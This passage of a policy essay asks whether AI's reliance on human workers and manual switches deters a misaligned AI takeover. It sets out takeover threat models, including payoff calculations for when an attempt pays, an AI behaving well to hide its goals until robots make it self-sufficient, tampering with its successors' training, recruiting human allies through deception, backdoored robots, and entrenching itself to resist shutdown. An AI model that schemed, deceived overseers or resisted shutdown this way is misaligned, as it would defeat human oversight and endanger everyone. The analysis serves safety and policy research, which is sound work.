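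*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan gives the two countries no way to settle disputes except by threatening to destroy each other's computing power. One of the scenario's writers replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than none. He also conceded that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, although the US would then have more. Threatening to destroy computing power may be enough to settle a dispute over a secret superintelligence project. But arguments over whether a warehouse machine counts as a robot would be far more common, and a threat to bomb data centers over one of them would not be believable.

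The proposed dividend might help with the partisan problem by giving voters of both parties a reason to keep the permit system. In the scenario, fees for robot and computing permits fund a payment of $45,000 to every American adult in 2032. The writers still don't expect their plan to happen. Five of them put the chance at between 3% and 15%, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040* (2026).

### Why chips are easier to verify than robots

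The most developed proposals for verifying an AI treaty focus on chips. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and training a leading model takes thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of power. The proposals differ mainly in how much they rely on cooperation.

| Proposal | What gets checked | Who checks | Response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Sales records, chip locations and data centers | Rival countries inspect each other | The rival destroys the cheat's data centers |
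| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Chip locations, new production and what the chips are used for | A coalition led by the US and China | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Shipments, chip locations and rivals' projects | Each country, partly by spying | Sabotage |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site at short notice, and would also use power data and whistleblowers. The researchers are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence. They warn that verification will get harder if governments wait,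 because chips will spread and more companies may learn to make them.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect much less cooperation. They argue that countries will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world with AI, and that fear of this will hold everyone back. This threat needs no treaty, but a country would use it to stop a rival's bid for power, not to stop a power plant's operator from quietly replacing its mechanics with machines. The think tank IFP recommends preparing for cooperation by building a fully verifiable data center, and for its absence by having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor a rival's AI computing without its consent.

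Plan A starts with sales records. Hamamoto explains that buyers of more than about $100 million worth of chips are the first to declare them, and that within a year the system accounts for holdings down to about $18 million. About 1% of chip sales remain untraceable, though satellite images later reveal half of those. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks a small leak of chips is tolerable because a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with open projects.

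A similar leak would matter much more for a human chokepoint. While a country with 1% of the world's chips is far behind in AI, one that hid 1% of its robots might already be able to run the most important sites without people. One percent of 80 million robots is 800,000, enough to staff 400 chip factories the size of TSMC's in Arizona if each robot could do one person's job.

Inspectors of robots would at least have more time than inspectors of chips. Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, worries that a country with enough chips could race to superintelligence in the few days before others noticed. Building a robot factory takes at least six months, and training robots to run a chip factory would probably take longer. Rules on chips, like rules on robots, would also have to settle which machines they cover. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains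 that if production of ordinary computers about doubled, they could need a cap or a redesign that stops them from training AI.

### Would competition wear the rules away?

Competition could win out over the rules without anyone breaking the law. Companies can build where the law doesn't apply, as the truck companies did in Texas. They can also ask for exemptions, each sensible on its own perhaps, like the NRC's decision to let NuScale run twelve reactors with three operators. And countries have no government above them to stop them from putting their own security first. A RAND paper on robots finds few if any ways to broadly restrict their combined abilities without risking economic competitiveness.

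Enforcement would also become harder as automation spread. A government that caught a small company cheating could close it, but closing the automated factories that produced much of the country's wealth would hurt millions of voters. Companies would also resist enforcement. Davidson notes that Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its products.

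One objection is that the payoff table assumes two rivals who choose independently. If both depend on the same supplier, a condition set by that supplier applies to both, and neither gains an advantage by cheating. For example, the export condition suggested earlier for ASML's machines would cost Intel, Samsung and TSMC roughly the same. PACCAR's request to Aurora shows that a supplier can keep a person in place even where the law doesn't require one, although PACCAR was worried about its trucks, not AI takeover.

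Insurers could also help enforce the rules. Boiler insurers began inspecting their customers' equipment in the 19th century because explosions cost them money. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a data center unless staff regularly tested a manual shutdown. But it would require staff only as long as they reduced its losses, and would offer a discount for using robots if they made fewer mistakes than people.

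Security agencies have a more lasting reason to want manual controls, because they worry about foreign hackers whether or not they worry about misaligned AI. A government that thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still require a power plant to keep switches that software can't block. The same government might want robots to do the repairs, so this reason supports overrides and manual fallback but not reserving work for people.

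Competition therefore looks likely to defeat a worldwide limit on robots, because cheating would bring huge gains and be hard to detect. Firms and states are much more likely to keep a manual switch, which costs little and can be tested by an inspector in a few minutes. Human servicing of EUV machines falls somewhere in between. ASML, the only supplier, can enforce it, but only until someone else learns to make the machines or ASML's customers learn to manage without its engineers. Unions would lose their power in the same way, since dockworkers can defend their jobs by closing the ports only while the ports can't run without them.

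## Whether dependence deters a takeover or only delays it

If governments and companies kept to the rules and AI still needed people to repair power lines and service chip machines, a misaligned AI might never attempt a takeover, or it might behave well until it no longer needed those people. No AI has yet been in that position, so the evidence consists of arguments about what it would gain and lose.

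### Why killing everyone might be suicide for an AI

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a very powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied in a post that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably doom itself too. Nobody would run the power plants or replace broken parts, and the AI's chips would wear out in about five to seven years. Making new chips would require unwritten knowledge that had died with the engineers.

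AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligent AI might work out how to do all these jobs, but argues that it could not be confident without practice and would be risking its future on untested skills. Good robot hands would not be enough, because most people have good hands and still could not service a chipmaking machine. The AI could practice first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals.

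That last point is weaker than it looks, because a hostile AI may not need to practice in secret. If Cotra is right that chip companies will automate as soon as they can, the companies will pay for the practice themselves, and a factory that ran for a year without staff would look like a commercial success. A reader of the post also objected that it overlooks partial solutions an AI would think of, such as stockpiling chips and spare parts or running fewer copies of itself while it learned.

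dnhkng expects AI to depend on the human chip supply chain for at least 10–20 years, and argues that it also needs a working economy. By his figures, a chip factory breaks even at about 70% of capacity and cannot keep going below 50–60%, so a fall in demand closes factories instead of just shrinking them. An AI that had seized the factories could run them at a loss, but it could not easily bring back a chemical supplier that had shut down.

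One speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the arguments of optimists and pessimists about AI risk, makes a similar case. The speaker expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself, so if civilization collapsed, the AI would die out but some people would survive. This argument holds only until AI can sustain itself, which would take decades by Lee's forecast and might take only a few years by Cotra's.

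### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They studied whether an AI could succeed and left aside whether it would try.

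The team concluded that nuclear weapons could not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. It could not rule out extinction from a combination of diseases, and it found that very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Killing the last survivors would be hard, since a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI trying to cause extinction would therefore have to keep acting after society had collapsed.

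This is why the study lists the ability to operate without human maintainers among four things the AI would need. The others are the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, and the ability to persuade people and avoid detection. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's prediction that, once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

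Vermeer says an AI would fail if it lacked any of the four requirements. But The Sociable's account of the greenhouse gas scenario lists only three, and operating without people is not one of them. The gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep heating the planet even if the AI that released them stopped running.

A takeover also requires much less than extinction. Critics of the study pointed out in a published rebuttal that conquerors seldom kill everyone they conquer. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The bombing was not the only cause, since the Dutch army had already been fighting for days and the Germans were threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Nearly everyone in the country was still alive after the surrender, and most went on working under the occupation.

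An AI that had gained control in this way could keep people at work for decades while it built machines to replace them, and decide only then whether to kill them. The ability to operate without people, which RAND treats as a condition for extinction, could therefore come after the takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who made a similar distinction. He put an irrecoverable loss of control 1–5 years away and human extinction 10–20 years away.

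### When an attempt would pay

A simple model helps to separate deterrence from delay. Let p be the chance that an AI defeats human resistance, and q the chance that it then keeps its hardware running. Full success is worth 1 to the AI, and failure is worth nothing. Never trying is worth w, which is whatever the AI can achieve while people stay in charge. An attempt pays if

p × q > w

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. With p = 0.5 and w = 0.2, an attempt pays only if q is above 0.4.

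| | AI still needs people (q = 0.1) | AI can nearly manage alone (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| People defeat the AI | 50% | 50% |
| The AI defeats people, but its hardware then fails | 45% | 10% |
| The AI wins and keeps running | 5% | 40% |
| Does an attempt pay? | No (0.05 is below 0.2) | Yes (0.4 is above 0.2) |

A human chokepoint keeps q low, which may stop a rational AI from attempting a takeover. If one tried anyway, there would be a 45% chance that both sides lost. Nuclear deterrence has the same drawback, since it protects nobody once a war begins.

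A manual switch lowers p instead. If it cut p to 0.2, an attempt would not be worthwhile for the AI even with q at 0.8, because 0.2 × 0.8 is only 0.16. With q at 0.1, the switch would reduce the chance that both sides lose from 45% to 18%. It would help people whether or not the AI was rational, which is a good reason to have a switch as well as a chokepoint.

Whether an AI attempts a takeover also depends on how much it would gain by never trying. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an AI that earns one unit of reward at each step until people shut it down. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, and each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, cooperating is worth about 50 units. Taking over is worth 99 units, minus what the AI would lose in the fight. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds,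 so the AI fights unless it would lose more than about 49 units in the fight.

If the takeover could fail, and fighting had no other downside, then with the same figures an attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 51%. But if the risk of shutdown were 10% per step, cooperating would be worth only about 9 units, and a 9% chance of success would be enough. An AI that expects people to shut it down soon has little to lose, so its dependence on them deters it less. Developers could raise w by letting an AI pursue harmless goals of its own, or by bargaining with it, though they would need some idea of its goals.

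### Why a patient AI would wait

In Saklakov's model, the AI fights at once or never, because its odds never change. He notes that the timing would be more complicated if they improved. As companies build more robots, q will probably rise, and an attempt that isn't worthwhile today may become so later. The AI in the example would cooperate while q was 0.1 and might attack once q passed 0.4. Until then, people would see only good behavior and could easily mistake it for alignment.

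*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes similar behavior in an AI that has found a way to tamper with its own rewards. To keep people from discovering this and shutting it down, the AI would have to wait until it had a workable takeover plan, and it might do its job well in the meantime to avoid suspicion.

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, is more hopeful about waiting. He suggests that an AI could escape human control by building an industrial base on Mars, which plausibly has the main raw materials, while importing precision parts from Earth. An early fight would cut off those parts, so the AI would have good reason to cooperate. As it moved its factories and computing off Earth, its risk of being shut down would fall without a war.

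Potapov thinks the Mars project would also give people longer to oversee AI. But in his account, the AI cooperates because that is the fastest way to stop needing people, and by the end people would have little leverage over it. He expects the project to take several decades to a century, and an AI that could become self-sufficient on Earth much sooner might not pursue it.

Waiting is risky for the AI as well. The Effective Altruism Forum post *can the ai afford to wait* points out that developers might change the AI's goals in training or abandon it for a newer model. The AI would have to weigh that risk against the better chance of success that would come with waiting.

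Suppose q starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.07 a year until it reaches 0.8 in year ten, while p stays at 0.5. Never attempting a takeover is worth nothing to this AI, because developers will eventually replace it.

| Yearly risk of detection or retraining | Best year to try | Chance of getting that far | Chance the AI wins | Chance both sides lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 82% | 33% | 8% |
| 10% | 8 | 43% | 14% | 7% |
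| 30% | 1 | 70% | 6% | 29% |

Closer oversight lowers the AI's chance of winning, but very close oversight also makes it act early, when it is most likely to bring down both itself and everyone else. This is another reason to pair oversight with measures that lower p. Very close oversight also makes bargaining more attractive. The AI facing a 30% yearly risk would do better to accept any deal worth more than 0.06 to it, if it could trust people to honor the deal.

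The AI waits because it expects q to rise. A law that reliably held q at 0.1 would remove that reason to wait, so a chokepoint deters best if it is permanent. But the AI would have to believe that the law would last. If each year lawmakers had a 10% chance of repealing the law and developers had a 10% chance of catching the AI, repeal would come first about half the time. The AI would also have a reason to campaign for repeal, perhaps with honest arguments about cost.

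A temporary chokepoint could make conflict more likely as it neared its end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that people and AI might each have an incentive to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. In Saklakov's model, peace breaks down as soon as the AI would lose nothing by fighting, because people who realize this will try to shut it down first. If everyone could see q approaching 0.4, people would want to act before it got there, and the AI would want either to act before they did or to hide how little it still needed them.

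### What a delay buys

If developers had a 10% chance each year of detecting or retraining any given misaligned AI, about 35% of these systems (0.9¹⁰) would remain undetected and unchanged after ten years. So even if dependence on humans only delayed a takeover attempt by ten years, developers would by then have detected or retrained nearly two-thirds of the systems that might have made one.

The real benefit could be smaller because some systems will be better than others at hiding. If half had a 20% chance of being caught each year and the other half could not be caught at all, the average chance in the first year would still be 10%, but 55% of the systems would remain after ten years. Those left would mostly be the best at deception. Experts also disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI in time, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

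Retraining does not necessarily make a system safe either. Replacing its goal is a disaster from the AI's point of view (see *can the ai afford to wait*), but for people it may just swap one bad goal for another. And if developers keep releasing misaligned systems, the number of them may not fall, even though each one is at risk of being retrained.

But AI companies now replace their leading models within a year or two, so 10% may be far too low. To wait a decade, a model would probably have to pass its goals on to its successors, for example by tampering with their training. That would be difficult, and developers would have a specific behavior to look for.

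Delay is most useful if people use the time to lower p, such as by fitting manual switches and keeping AI away from weapons. If armies hand more of their work to AI instead, p could rise along with q, and the AI would gain more from the delay than people would.

### Ruling people instead of killing them

AI Impacts' argument is about an AI that kills everyone, but an AI that kept people alive could keep its maintenance staff too. Suppose it had only a 30% chance of gaining control this way, because it would have to leave its opponents alive, but a 90% chance of keeping its hardware running. The attempt would be worth 0.27, which is more than 0.2, so the AI might gain by taking control even while it still needed people.

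Economists have studied how rulers treat subjects who cannot resist. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies their ideas to a misaligned superintelligence that wants what people produce. If it takes everything, people have no reason to produce much again. If it takes only part, as a tax, it can collect the same amount every year. It will prefer the tax if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

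S is what the AI gets by taking everything once, s is what it can take each year after that, and T is the yearly tax. The discount factor δ (delta) measures the AI's patience, meaning how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI will choose the tax as long as δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be very patient.

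He also considers an AI that gets only one chance to take what people have. People could protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, since nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet. A patient enough AI would then pay in advance for anything more. Keeping production that low would be hard, because millions of people would have to accept poverty together, and anyone who produced a surplus would be worth robbing.

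The AI in Thompson's tax example is what he calls a "rational autocrat", and he says the same logic applies if it enslaves people. In both cases, the patient AI has already taken over, and its dependence on people keeps them alive but not free. Thompson calls his conclusions optimistic, and they are when compared with extinction.

Even that protection may not last, because the tax is worth collecting only while people produce something the AI wants. If better machines reduced T from 40 to 15, δ would have to be at least 0.94. Thompson replies that the AI may still do better to leave simple work to people and spend its own time on harder problems. But farmers got rid of most of their horses, which could still do simple work, once feeding a horse cost more than its work was worth. A law that reserved essential tasks for people could keep T high, but only if the AI could not change the law after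 taking over.

In Saklakov's analysis, a more patient AI has a stronger reason to seize power, but in Thompson's it treats people better afterwards. A patient AI is also more likely to wait until it can succeed. Some researchers have proposed building AI that cares only about the near future, since it would have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would be more likely to take everything at once.

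### Winning by numbers, with human help

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI would not have to be more intelligent than people to take over. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

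People could still unplug the servers, so Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well at first, as most rebels do before a revolution, while they set up a safe headquarters. The AIs could recruit people through deception, threats, or honest promises of better treatment after the AIs won. These allies would rent buildings and servers in their own names, so the police would see only an ordinary business. The AIs could also help companies make robots with hidden back doors, then take control of them later.

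This is mainly an argument that p could be high. A headquarters would still need electricity and spare parts, and its chips would still wear out. But willing allies could also raise q, because the AI would need only enough people to keep its own sites running. AI Impacts replies that the AI would have to win over every group whose skills it needs, in many countries at once, which is much harder than persuading a few people. Cotra worries that automation will leave only a few people to persuade. AI can already out-argue skilled human persuaders.

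The number of robots available on the first day would make a big difference. Suppose an AI needed ten million robots to sustain itself and could double its stock every year. Without technicians, it would lose a fifth of its remaining servers each year, as in the earlier data center example. If it started with 10,000 robots, it would take about ten years to reach ten million, and only about 11% of its servers would still work by then. If it started with a million, it would take a little over three years and still have nearly half its servers.

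An AI would struggle to build a million robots in secret because someone would have to supply the gears, motors and electricity. Taking over robots that companies had built openly would be much easier. Inspectors who looked only for hidden factories could miss the larger danger of a legal robot fleet that accepts commands over a network. The on-site operator rule for robots would help reduce that danger.

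### Mistaken and indifferent AIs

Deterrence depends on what an AI believes. If q were 0.1 but the AI thought it was 0.5, it would value an attempt at 0.25 and go ahead. It would then have a 5% chance of winning and a 45% chance of ruining both sides. An AI could make this mistake by trusting a simulation of a chip factory that left out knowledge the engineers never wrote down.

With many AIs, the most overconfident one is the most likely to act. If each of 20 systems had an independent 5% chance of overestimating its abilities badly enough to act, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Readers of *can the ai afford to wait* disagreed about how likely such errors are. One expected any AI with a real chance of disempowering humanity to reason well about the odds. Another thought such an AI might understand the world well but still be irrational about its own values and future.

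Governments could reduce the risk that an AI wrongly concludes it can do without human workers by making its dependence on them obvious. Published drills showing how quickly a data center fails without its staff would be harder to misjudge than a legal rule. The drills would also show an AI what it needed to fix, but companies trying to automate the same jobs would learn that anyway.

An AI might also understand its odds of survival and not care. AI Impacts replies that an AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, while one without such goals has less reason to kill everyone. It concedes that people sometimes commit murder-suicide and that an AI could too.

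Dependence also might not deter an AI that could finish what it wanted before its chips wore out, that wanted a result that would last without it, or that was following orders from a person who wanted everyone dead. The threat of losing power lines wouldn't deter an AI that causes a disaster by accident. In these cases, a working off switch would help more than any amount of dependence.

### When people need AI too

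If hospitals, power grids and armies come to rely on AI, people may not dare to withdraw their labor from it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "irreversible entanglement". They expect each gain in efficiency to make AI harder to remove, until people have lost the skills to manage without it. A country that switched off its AI defenses would also be exposed to rivals that had not.

An AI could encourage this deliberately. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Dan Hendrycks's prediction that the most capable AI agents will work their way into power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives so that nobody can easily turn them off. An AI that did this could then threaten a strike of its own.

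The table gives a rough estimate of how much this could weaken a chokepoint. It shows how likely a takeover would have to be before withdrawing labor was worth its cost, again assuming that a takeover would cost 20 years of the world's output and that withdrawing labor would certainly prevent it.

| What a shutdown of AI would cost | Chance of a takeover needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 5% of a year's output | 0.25% |
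| Half a year's output | 2.5% |
| Ten years' output, because basic services collapse | 50% |

If refusing to work had only an even chance of stopping the takeover, a takeover would have to be twice as likely to justify refusing, and in the last case people would have to be certain of it. Officials would seldom be that sure. They would also have to accept visible deaths in hospitals now to prevent a disaster that many people thought imaginary.

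Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe an organization that has the legal authority and physical means to switch off an AI but no workable way to operate without it. They recommend independent backup systems, staff who keep their skills, and tested switchover plans. A second copy of the same model would not count as a backup, because it could share the fault that made the shutdown necessary. They also note that stopping one AI may not stop a process in which other systems or people have already acted on its output.

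dnhkng sees the mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to cooperate, since neither can safely turn on the other. The balance would be unstable, though, if AI could replace people faster than people could replace AI. It would also leave people exposed to a slower loss of control that involves no attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy that gradually shifts land, energy and raw materials towards AI, until some things people need become expensive or unavailable. No AI would have to attempt a takeover, so there would be no single moment at which workers knew they should refuse.

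A strike would also harm people and the AI at different speeds. If lineworkers stopped repairing the grid, patients could die long before a data center with its own generators ran out of fuel. If ASML's engineers stopped work, hospitals would be largely unaffected at first, but so would an AI whose chips had years of life left. The most useful refusal would hurt the AI quickly and people very little. Technicians who refused to restart the cooling at an AI company's data center could do that, as long as the local hospital did not depend on the same servers.
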